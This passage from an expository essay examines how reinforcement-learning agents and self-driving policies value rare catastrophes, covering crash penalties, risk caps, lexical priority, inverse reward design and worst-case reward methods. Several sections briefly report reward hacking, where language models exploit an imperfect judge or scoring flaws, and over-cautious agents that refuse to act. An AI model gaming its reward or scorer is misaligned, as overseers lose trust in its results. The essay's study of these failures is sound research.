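The dummy scene came from six trials in Wisconsin, in which a person drove a research van slowly while somebody pulled the dummy across its path on a cart. In some trials the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle, and some had snow on the ground. The researchers took five moments from before each crossing and five from during it, and had each world model choose between driving on and braking. They counted the human driver's action as correct.

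| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| New model | 90% | 100% |

The new model made three errors, all at the last moment before the dummy moved, and each time it chose to brake too early. The 30 moments in each column come from only six crossings, so they are weaker evidence than 30 separate tests.

A larger test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 1. In each scene, two driving policies had proposed different paths, and only one of them was good. Always following the same policy would have scored less than 0.6. Using Vista's predictions to choose between the paths scored 0.637, and using the new model's predictions scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

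A car could not yet use this model while driving, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video and covers only the view ahead. It could help train or test a policy in advance, though. From recordings of accidents, a model can learn that a car which keeps going will hit the van, but not how large the penalty for hitting it should be.

### How driving changes with the size of the penalty

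Engineers set the value of a crash by hand, and the values they choose would be alarming as real preferences. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. If a crash ended the trip, a car with these values should set out whenever its chance of crashing was below 57 percent. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns −5 to any stretch of driving with a collision or a departure from the road of more than half a meter, regardless of the damage.

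*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared how published reward functions rate a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven rated the crash higher. The paper then calculated how often a car could crash before each function would rate staying parked above driving. Even the strictest function would rate driving higher until the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

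Cars trained with these rewards don't necessarily drive that badly, because a policy can often avoid a crash while giving up almost no other reward, so even a small penalty is enough to make it do so. Sisask and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. In their simulator, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in meters per second. They drew C at random between 0 and 1 for each car and gave it to the policy as an input, so they could see how driving varied with the penalty from a single training run.

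Cars with C below 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of collisions between vehicles, although a random pair of cars would include one only 19 percent of the time. When one car had a low C, the other car's value made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one. A separate coefficient set the penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with low values hit the edge more often, but the rate stopped falling above 0.25. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a moderate penalty already outweighs the small benefit of hitting the edge.

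That result applies to roads where a car gains nothing by leaving the lane. It doesn't show what a car would do if it had to choose between two harms. The formula would matter in that choice, because it sets the penalty for a crash at 20 meters per second at only twice the penalty for one at 5, though the faster crash involves 16 times the energy.

Raising the penalty can also make driving worse. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a policy to recover from a skid and avoid a collision. Increasing the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered its success rate, possibly because the policy became too cautious to make the sharp corrections needed. *MindDrive* (2025) found that penalizing missed stop signs significantly improved a simulated car's overall driving. Another penalty made the car noticeably worse at overtaking. Lu and colleagues got their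 best results when the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road had similar weights.

A very large crash penalty can stop a new policy from learning to drive at all. Suppose a trip is worth 10 units and a crash is worth -30,000. Driving is then better than staying parked only if the policy crashes on fewer than about 1 trip in 3,000. A new policy crashes far more often, so it correctly learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. *Reward (Mis)design* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, but engineers still have to decide what that value is.

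## When the size of the loss has to be known

Most of the machines described so far avoid disasters without accurate values for them. A policy trained with a crash penalty that is far too small may still drive well, and a machine that copies the village drivers takes the long road however bad a fall would be. On one view, the exact value therefore makes no difference, because a machine only has to avoid the disaster. The opposing view is that a machine can rarely bring the risk to zero, and that it needs a value for the disaster whenever it accepts a little more risk in exchange for something else.

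Suppose a landslide permanently closes the long road and damages the widened mountain road, which now carries a 2 in 10,000 chance of a fall. The only other way to the town is a hill track that takes 50 units longer and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. The track lowers the chance of a fall by 1 in 10,000, so it is worth the extra time only if the loss from a fall is more than 500,000 units. The drivers' earlier choices are consistent with any loss from 10,000 to 1,000,000 units, so they don't show which route is better.

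A machine that takes the track wastes 49 units on every trip if the loss is 10,000, and one that takes the mountain road wastes 50 if the loss is 1,000,000. Staying at home doesn't help if the penalty for canceling a trip is, say, 500 units, because even at the highest possible loss the track's total penalty is only 150 units, 50 for the time and 100 for the risk.

### Penalties that are large enough

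The best argument for ignoring the size of the loss is that beyond a certain point it stops affecting behavior. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An agent loses 1 unit per step and can end its task either in an unsafe state after one step or at the goal after two. If the penalty for the unsafe state is below 2, the agent ends there. If the penalty is above 2, whether it is 3 or 3 billion, the agent goes to the goal.

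They prove that a penalty of this kind exists for a broad class of tasks. Once the penalty for unsafe endings exceeds

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

and also exceeds the worst ordinary reward, the best policy is the one with the lowest chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the other rewards are. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, and D is the longest that any policy takes, on average, to finish. C is the smallest difference that any two policies make to the chance of ending safely.

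A penalty above the bound produces the safest behavior, so a designer can use one without knowing the true loss only if people would give up any ordinary benefit for that safety. The bound rises as the options become more alike in risk. If the two village roads differed in risk by only 1 in 10 million, the penalty would have to exceed 500 million before the machine took the track. That machine would give up 50 units to remove a risk of 1 in 10 million, although the drivers accepted a risk a hundred times larger to save 10 units.

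Nangue Tasse and colleagues' practical algorithm has a different problem on these roads, because it treats C as 1 and sets the penalty from the best and worst values the learner has estimated so far. A fall would then count as about as bad as the worst ordinary trip, a few hundred units at most, so the machine would take the mountain road. The penalty grows as accidents lower the estimates, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real mountain road.

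### Caps on the probability of disaster

Engineers often limit the probability of a loss instead of stating its size. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an error state and look for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold the user chooses. They applied this method to a tank that feeds a distillation column.

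A cap has advantages. Villagers may find it easier to agree on "at most 1 fall in 5,000 trips" than on a number of units. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs also points out, in an article on planning research for NASA, that an arbitrary penalty on failure can't explicitly limit the probability that a mission fails.

But a cap implies a price. Let x be the share of trips on which the machine takes the hill track. It then spends 50x extra units per trip on average, and its chance of a fall is (2 − x)/10,000. To find the cheapest policy under a cap δ, the usual method adds the excess risk to the cost, multiplied by a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier:

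50x + λ × ((2 − x)/10,000 − δ).

Moving one more trip to the track adds 50 units to the total and subtracts λ/10,000. The machine minimizes the total by never taking the track if λ is below 500,000 and by always taking it if λ is above 500,000. Under a cap of 1.5 in 10,000, it takes the track on half the trips, which minimizes the total only if λ is exactly 500,000. The multiplier λ has the same role in the total as the loss from a fall, so choosing this cap implicitly sets that loss at 500,000 units.

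This holds beyond the village example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner with a cap on an average cost c solves the same problem as one with no cap and the reward r − λc. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. The NASA researchers chose a cap because penalties could not guarantee a failure rate, but they also solve their problem by turning the cap into a cost with a multiplier.

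The table shows the price that different caps imply if the machine can also cancel a trip for 500 units.

| Cap on the chance of a fall per trip | Cheapest way to meet it | Implied loss from a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | Mountain road every time | 0 |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | Mountain road and hill track equally often | 500,000 |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | Hill track on half the trips, cancel the rest | 4,500,000 |
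| 0 | Cancel every trip | At least 4,500,000 |

The implied loss in the last two rows is more than four times the highest value that fits the drivers' choices. A council that picked a cap of 0.5 in 10,000 because it sounded prudent would be overruling the drivers, probably without noticing. The implied loss also depends on how much longer the hill track takes. With a cap of 1.5 in 10,000, it would be 50,000 if the track took only 5 units longer and 1,000,000 if it took 100 units longer. The same cap in two villages could therefore imply losses for the same fall that differ by a factor of 20.

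If the machine has to use the same road for every trip, the cap implies a less exact value for the loss. A cap of 1.5 in 10,000 then forces the machine onto the track, a choice consistent with any loss above 500,000.

A strict cap may also be impossible to meet. If the passenger will die without a doctor, so that canceling isn't an option, a cap of zero rules out both roads and leaves the machine with no permitted choice. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) notes that hard constraints can make a controller very conservative or leave the problem without a solution. The method in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) assumes that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the cap.

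Whoever sets a cap also has to choose the period it covers. A machine that drives the mountain road once a day, with a 2 in 10,000 chance of a fall on each trip, has about a 52 percent chance of at least one fall in ten years. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that this is a problem for any absolute limit on risk. Under a limit of 2 in 10,000, a Monday trip and a Tuesday trip at 1.5 in 10,000 each are permissible separately but not together. A price doesn't have this problem, because the expected losses of the two trips add up.

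### Ranking disaster below everything else

Another way to avoid a number is to give safety absolute priority. The machine first picks the options with the lowest chance of disaster and considers time, comfort and money only to break ties. Philosophers and computer scientists call this ordering lexical, or lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by the first letter, then the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies it with AI safety in mind and notes that any gain in the first priority, however small, outweighs a large gain in the second.

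Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* examines a version that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel have defended for public policy. This version uses two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so its average is the negative of the probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits and matters only when options tie on the first.

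On the village roads, this rule favors the hill track over the mountain road whether the track takes 50 units longer or 50,000, and would do so even if the track were safer by only 1 in a billion. Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk in practice, so ordinary goods would almost never count, and errors in the seventh decimal place of the estimated odds would decide where the machine drives.

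Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its test run in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justifiable but doubts that anyone could be 100 percent certain of its safety. The lexical rule would have required cancelling it if any doubt remained, however much physicists stood to learn.

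If we repair the rule by ignoring risks below some tiny threshold, one more skeptical scientist could push the estimate just over it, and that negligible change in the odds would make the experiment unacceptable at any benefit. Blurring the threshold creates a different problem. Suppose someone offers a government a richer economy in return for a negligible chance of extinction, then a still richer one for a slightly larger chance, and so on. If no single small step matters, the government should prefer each new offer to the one before. But the last offer carries a risk that clearly isn't negligible, so the government should prefer the first offer to the last. Its preferences then form a cycle, unless at some step the rule permits neither option.

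*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar repair from robotics, in which a machine may give up a specified amount of the higher objective in pursuit of a lower one. In the village, the machine may take the mountain road if this allowance is a little over 1 in 10,000, but not if it is a little under. The allowance works like a cap, and whoever sets it is deciding how much of the higher objective the lower one is worth.

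Bartha and his coauthors argue that when nobody can pin down the odds or the losses, a simple rule may give better results than a calculation with invented numbers. Stefánsson partly accepts this practical defense, and also concedes that extinction may differ in kind from everything short of it. For a fall into a ravine, the rule works as a shortcut when every plausible loss favors the safer option. It gives the right answer on the original mountain road, where refusing was correct for any loss above 10,000 units. For the choice between the two new roads, it is right only if the loss exceeds 500,000 units.

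### Evidence that too much caution does harm

A machine made to err on the safe side can be so cautious that it does badly even by the standard of safety. One early method, Q̂-learning, rates each action by the worst total reward that could follow from it, however unlikely. Gaskett tested it in 2003 on a simulated cliff where the agent's moves sometimes went astray, and the method's extreme pessimism did more harm than good, according to García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter also report this finding when explaining why their own agent considers only the more plausible worlds.

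If a run of bad luck could carry the agent over the edge from any square, every square has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer a step toward the goal, or even a step away from the cliff. Gaskett's alternative mixes the value of the best next action with that of the worst. With equal weights, the agent sometimes reached the goal, which the fully pessimistic agent did not. This is a small simulation, but the fully pessimistic rule would have the same flaw in any environment where every state carries some risk.

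Conservative early training can also cause problems later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on fixed data at three levels of conservatism, then continued training each version on feedback from an imperfect automatic judge. The more conservative the first stage, the more the model later exploited the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at math problems. The evidence is thin because the study tested only three levels.

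How pessimism is distributed across the options also matters, not only how much there is. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that a heavily pessimistic learner can generalize better than a mildly pessimistic one if its pessimism respects the symmetries of the task. In the village, subtracting a million units from the value of each road would leave the choice between them unchanged, while subtracting 60 from the hill track alone could reverse it.

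One real case is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Blood thinners can cause bleeding, but according to *MRI Screening for Chronic Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation*, one of them, warfarin, cuts strokes in these patients by an estimated 65 to 68 percent. The paper also reports that 31.7 percent of patients die within a year of a stroke from this condition, compared with 13.7 percent after other strokes. Yet doctors often withhold the drugs. *A Survey of Saudi General Practitioners on the Use of Thromboprophylaxis Guidelines* cites Australian evidence that 19 to 37 percent of hospital patients at higher risk of stroke were not taking them.

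Gebreyohannes, Bhagavathula and Tegegn (2018), in *Poor outcomes associated with antithrombotic undertreatment in patients with atrial fibrillation*, name fear of bleeding as the main reason for undertreatment, which they link to worse outcomes in the records of an Ethiopian hospital. Records alone can't prove that undertreatment caused those outcomes, since doctors may withhold the drugs from the frailest patients. *The Importance of Appropriate Dosing of Nonvitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants* adds that withholding treatment can be appropriate for some patients, but that most bleeds are manageable compared with a disabling stroke.

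Researchers can count the untreated patients and their strokes, but whether these doctors are too cautious depends on how bad a bleed is relative to a stroke. If treating 100 patients for a year would prevent 4 strokes and cause 1 serious bleed, withholding the drug is right only if a bleed is more than four times as bad as a stroke. According to *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a plan for a study of doctors and patients, current treatment rates are appropriate if both groups understand the options and dread bleeding enough to refuse the drug. If patients mind bleeding less than their doctors do, the doctors' caution leads to many strokes.

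### Which choices depend on the number

A machine needs to know the size of the loss only if it has no option with almost no risk and tolerable drawbacks. While the long road was open, the machine had such an option, and it only needed to know that drivers refused the mountain road. A car that can avoid a cyclist by braking gently also has such an option.

Where every option carries some risk, a designer can divide the extra penalty for the safer option by the risk it removes. The result is a threshold, and the safer option is better if the loss is above it. In the village, the data are consistent with losses from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A detour of 5 units that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall has a threshold of 5,000, so the machine should take it at every loss in that range. A detour of 50 units that removes a 1 in 100 million chance has a threshold of 5 billion, so the machine should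 skip it. The designer needs more information about the loss only when the threshold is inside the range, as it is for the hill track, at 500,000.

Even then, the machine only needs an estimate of whether the loss is above or below 500,000, not the exact figure. Someone could get that by asking a driver whether she would spend 50 units to cut the chance of a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A wrong answer does little harm if the true loss is close to the threshold. If the true loss is 600,000 and the machine takes the mountain road, it does only 10 units worse per trip, on average, than it could have.

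The odds need the same check as the loss. If the hill track reduces the risk by between 0.5 and 2 in 10,000, its threshold lies between 250,000 and 1,000,000, and a driver who puts the loss at 600,000 still can't tell whether the track is worth taking. The range inferred for the loss also depends on the odds the drivers had in mind, so if they underestimated the risk on the widened road, many choices that looked settled become uncertain again.

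## Whether caution can be inferred or has to be assumed

When the loss could be above or below the 500,000-unit threshold and nobody is available to ask, the machine has to favor one possibility. A cautious machine takes the hill track. Some argue that a machine can learn this caution from evidence, because it can identify the situations its data don't cover and act carefully there. Others argue that identifying those situations doesn't determine which error the machine should risk, so a designer always supplies the caution, sometimes without realizing it.

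If evidence is enough to infer caution, better data and better estimates of uncertainty will make machines safer. Otherwise, somebody has to deliberately choose an assumption about the states demonstrators never visit, and check it.

### Reading a stated reward in context

The case for inferring caution starts with the fact that designers forget things. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favors the target and penalizes grass. If the robot then meets lava, to which her reward function gives no sensible value, it may drive in if it takes the function literally.

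Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants in the situations she had in mind. Those situations contained no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore consider the two reward functions equally likely.

In their model, a reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as how much grass or lava the robot crosses. The probability that a designer writes down a particular set of weights is proportional to

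e^(βV),

where V is the true reward that a robot following those weights would earn, on average, in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Because the training environment has no lava, V doesn't depend on the true weight of lava. If the robot's initial beliefs treat the weights as independent, the inference doesn't change its beliefs about lava. The robot learns that Alice's reward gives no information about lava, but not that lava is bad.

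The planner makes the robot avoid states whose value it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximizes its average reward over all the possible reward weights acts as if it were certain of the average weights, so its uncertainty has no effect. They instead draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot plan for the worst of them.

Suppose the village council writes a reward function that subtracts 1 per unit of time, with only flat roads in mind. The machine initially treats every value of a fall from −1,000 to 1,000 units as equally likely. The average is 0, so a machine that plans for the average takes the mountain road to save 10 units. A machine that plans for the worst also takes it, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units lowers the expected reward by only 1 unit. If the range is −1,000,000 to 1,000,000, the worst case lowers the expected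 reward by about 1,000 units per trip, and the machine that plans for the worst stays on the long road. The council's reward function is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the range that the designer chose.

Planning for the worst also requires a zero point for comparing rewards. If the designer sets the reward of the starting state to zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. If she sets the reward of the training environment's average features to zero, it tends to do what it would have done in training. In the village, the machine would stay in the garage with the first choice and take the long road with the second. The second worked best in a preliminary test, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

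"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers per square whose typical values depended on the terrain. The robot that inferred its reward entered lava less often than the one that took the stated reward literally. Both did much worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

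The method also makes a robot avoid unforeseen good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". It requires the true reward to be close to some weighted sum of the features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption and takes the features as given.

### Disagreement between reward models

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) try to produce caution without listing dangers or safe actions. They train 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward in familiar situations, each with different random starting settings and a different order of examples. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations but often differ in new ones.

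A planner then repeatedly draws N networks at random and improves the policy on the k networks that give it the lowest scores. With k = 1 and N = 20, it improves the policy on only the lowest-scoring network in each draw. When k equals N, it improves the policy's average score across all the networks drawn.

Their first task uses images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an eleventh action, effectively asking for help, always earns 0.25. The researchers then showed the trained systems pictures of clothing and letters. A policy that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2 percent of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy asked on 89 percent of them and on 68 percent of the letters, but on only 2 percent of ordinary digits. Many of the letters on which it didn't ask, such as "o" and "s", look like digits.

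The next task has no help action. Naming a 9 earns 10 if correct and loses about 1.2 if wrong, while naming a 0 earns 1 or loses about 0.2. The cautious choice for an unfamiliar picture is therefore a low number, and the more cautious policies chose lower numbers for clothing. A third task has the help action again, but asking brings a large penalty unless a signal shows that help is available. The cautious policies often asked about clothing when the signal was on and never when it was off.

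The last task is a small driving game. The car earns 1 point for each square it moves forward and loses points equal to twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they also appear on the road. Policies that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some networks had generalized from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the cautious planner gave weight to their predictions.

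This is the best evidence that a machine can learn what to be cautious about, since nobody told the car that obstacles on the road were dangerous. But several of the designers' choices affected how cautious it was. The 89 percent figure comes from planning for each picture separately. When the same 1-of-20 method planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on 29 percent of them. For letters, the same change reduced the figure from 68 to 6 percent.

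The networks also need enough data to recognize a safe option. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1 percent of the digits, making the planner more cautious didn't make it ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gave a small reward. With 10 percent of the digits, the more cautious planner did ask for help more often.

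The size of the loss is a further problem. The car's top speed is 3, so the largest collision penalty in training is 6 units. Training on such rewards gives networks no basis for predicting a loss of 30,000, and a planner that uses them would probably approach a ravine much as it approaches an obstacle.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Some answers score well only because they exploit flaws in the scoring. The method trains a small model to predict a fixed set of features on familiar text, then treats a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers reduced this exploitation. The errors show which answers to distrust, but a designer still has to decide how many points to subtract for a given error.

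### Why the worst case needs a limit

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a designer who plans for the worst reward function that fits the data can completely fail to avoid such choices. The paper examines a method that chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy.

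In their example, a demonstrator has three actions, all of which lead to the same place, and always takes action 1. The learner has to act in a new environment. Actions 1 and 2 leave it where it is, but action 3 leads to a second place where it stays forever. Let x be any positive number. These two reward functions both fit the demonstrations:

- Function A gives 0 for all three actions and x per step in the second place. The demonstrator had no reason to prefer any action, so action 1 was as good as the others.
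- Function B gives x for action 1 and x per step in the second place, but 0 for actions 2 and 3. Action 1 was the best choice.

Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 as much as it would one step earlier. If the learner always takes action 1, its regret under function A is 9x. If it always takes action 2, its regret under function B is 10x, and if it takes action 3, its regret is x. The regret of any mixture of actions under function B also grows in proportion to x. Since x can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and the method can't rank them.

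The remedy is to limit the rewards beforehand, for example to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias a particular limit introduces. The limit can determine the machine's choice between the mountain road and the hill track, which costs 50 more units and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. If the drivers have only refused risks, the loss from a fall could be anything from 10,000 units up. The track's worst-case regret is 49 units, at a loss of 10,000. If the designer limits the loss to 900,000, the mountain road's worst-case regret is 40 units, so the machine takes the road. A limit of 1,100,000 raises that regret to 60, so the machine takes the track.

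If there is no limit on how bad a disaster could be, only the mountain road has infinite regret, because no unknown outcome here could be extremely good. The machine therefore takes the track however small the difference in risk, as it would under a rule that ranks disaster below every other outcome.

Averaging over the possible reward functions doesn't remove the assumption either. Lazzati and Metelli consider an environment with four possible fixed policies and give equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. If this weighting were neutral, each policy would be best under a quarter of the reward functions, but when the learner cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, one policy is best under only a sixth. Their own method uses a weighting that treats all policies equally, but it also covers only a bounded set of rewards.

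*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a stated reward that is known to be imperfect and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. The agent trains against the worst reward function that has a correlation of r with the stated one, measured over the situations that the reference policy visits. The lower r is, the more heavily the training penalizes departures from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the stated reward is about 6.6 times as large at r = 0.3, the value used for a traffic task, as at r = 0.9, the value used for managing blood glucose. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose each value by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case score.

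Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation puts no limit on the reward, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude any run that reaches such a state from the worst-case score and report separately how often policies reach one. This is a sensible way to compare methods, since a single such visit would otherwise decide the result. But a careful reference policy never visits catastrophic states, so the score leaves them out. The separate count may also be too low. It was zero in two of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the network that detects these visits may have missed rare events.

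Kim and colleagues, who learn from several imperfect demonstrators, require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by at least a margin δ, which the designer chooses. They prove that a policy that spends a share m of its time on such actions falls short of the best policy by at least δm − ε, where ε is the smallest shortfall that any demonstrator declared. The data determine which actions the margin applies to but not its size, so the same minimum applies to the ravine and to a safe new bridge.

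The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn*, which can abstain from acting, needs no limit on the loss. Instead, the designer supplies a limit on how fast the reward can fall with distance from familiar inputs. The paper proves that an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. The paper's algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar inputs. That distance grows slowly with the number of rounds and is about 14 for a million rounds. If the reward falls by at most 1 unit per unit of distance, a bad try loses at most about 14 units. If the true rate is 1,000, it can lose about 14,000.

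### What each method leaves to the designer

The table compares these methods with others from earlier sections.

| Method | What comes from data | What the designer sets | What happens if the setting is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learning | How well the records cover each action | The penalty for uncertainty and the floor for unrecorded actions | Too mild: a few lucky trips make a dangerous road look good. Too harsh: the machine ignores good roads with few records. |
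| Golden Handcuffs | Which events are new | The imagined loss, L | Too small: the agent may be the first to cause a disaster. Too large: it relies on mentors for much longer. |
| Asking for help when nothing similar is on record | The mentor's answers | The similarity measure | The agent treats an icy bend as a familiar wet one. |
| Abstaining far from familiar inputs | The results of actions near familiar inputs | The distance measure and how fast rewards can fall | Mistakes cost far more than the designer planned for. |
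| Inverse reward design | Which parts of the stated reward the training environment tested | The range of possible rewards, the planner and the zero point | Range too narrow: the robot accepts deadly risks. Poor zero point: it may never leave the start. |
| Disagreement between reward models | Where the models disagree | k, N and how the networks train | Too mild: the car drives at full speed toward obstacles. |
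| Worst correlated reward | How the stated reward varies under the reference policy | The correlation r | Too high: the agent exploits flaws in the stated reward. Too low: it barely improves on the reference policy. |
| Margin on unvisited actions | Which actions no demonstrator took | The margin δ | Too small: leaving the data costs almost nothing. Too large: the machine rejects safe new roads. |
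| Carefulness signals | How much care people take | What each level of care costs and how much risk it removes | The estimated loss is wrong by a similar factor. |
| Collision penalties | Which actions lead to a collision | The weight of the penalty | Too low: the car hits things. Too high: it may stay parked. |

In most rows, the data show where to be careful and the designer decides how careful to be. Carefulness signals are the main exception, because how much care people take is evidence of how large the loss would be. The designer's settings in that row are also easier to check than a margin or a floor. An engineer can time how long a driver takes to slow down and estimate from accident records how much slowing down reduces risk.

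### Learning the direction but not the strength

A middle position is that a machine can learn which outcomes to avoid, but not how much to give up to avoid them. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. The agent first learns to predict catastrophes by practicing in many simulated environments, where they do no harm. It then has to act in an unfamiliar environment, such as one with a wider car, where a catastrophe ends the run.

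One version of the agent plans for the worst half of the outcomes it predicts. The other subtracts λ times the predicted probability of a catastrophe from the reward. The agent earned more reward with fewer failures than the alternatives in four settings. It learned from practice which actions lead to catastrophes, though in the second version the designers had to label the catastrophic states. In both versions the designers decided how cautious the agent was, by setting the fraction of one half "heuristically" in the first and choosing λ in the second.

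The middle position claims too much about whether unfamiliar states are good or bad. The robot has learned where its knowledge ends, not that lava is bad. Its planner treats anything unfamiliar as bad, so it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. *Learning When Not to Learn* defends this assumption by arguing that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes from general experience of the world, not from the robot's data.

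The position also claims too little about how strong caution should be. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) has an agent guard against a range of possible dynamics that shrinks as the agent learns about its environment. In a standard safety problem, this amounts to planning for the average of the worst outcomes, with the agent's remaining uncertainty determining how severe those outcomes are. Evidence therefore determines part of the strength of the agent's caution, which is how much it guards against being wrong about the odds, but doesn't reveal how bad a fall is.

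People's graded choices, such as how much they slow down at a bend, can reveal how bad they think a crash would be, if the learner makes the right assumptions about their beliefs and how much they value their time. The middle position therefore holds for logs that contain only avoidance, but not in general.

Two experiments could distinguish these claims. In the driving game, researchers could remove the obstacles from the ditches during training. If the car still slowed down for obstacles on the road, its caution would come from the planner rather than from experience of collisions. Researchers could also multiply the penalty for hitting an obstacle in a ditch by 10 or 100 while keeping k and N the same. If the strength of caution comes from the data, the car should accept correspondingly smaller risks on the road.

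Another test could use people in a driving simulator. Researchers would tell each participant the odds of a fall and randomly assign a fine of $1, $10 or $100 for falling. One learner would see only which road each person took, and another would also see how fast they drove. Even if everyone avoided the dangerous road, the second learner might tell the three groups apart, provided that people with larger fines slowed down more at the bends on the road they took. The researchers would then check whether its estimates of the three losses were in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, and whether they predicted the same people's choices at new odds. If the order was right but the ratios were far off, the second learner would have inferred from the drivers' care which falls were worse, but a designer would still have to decide how much worse.
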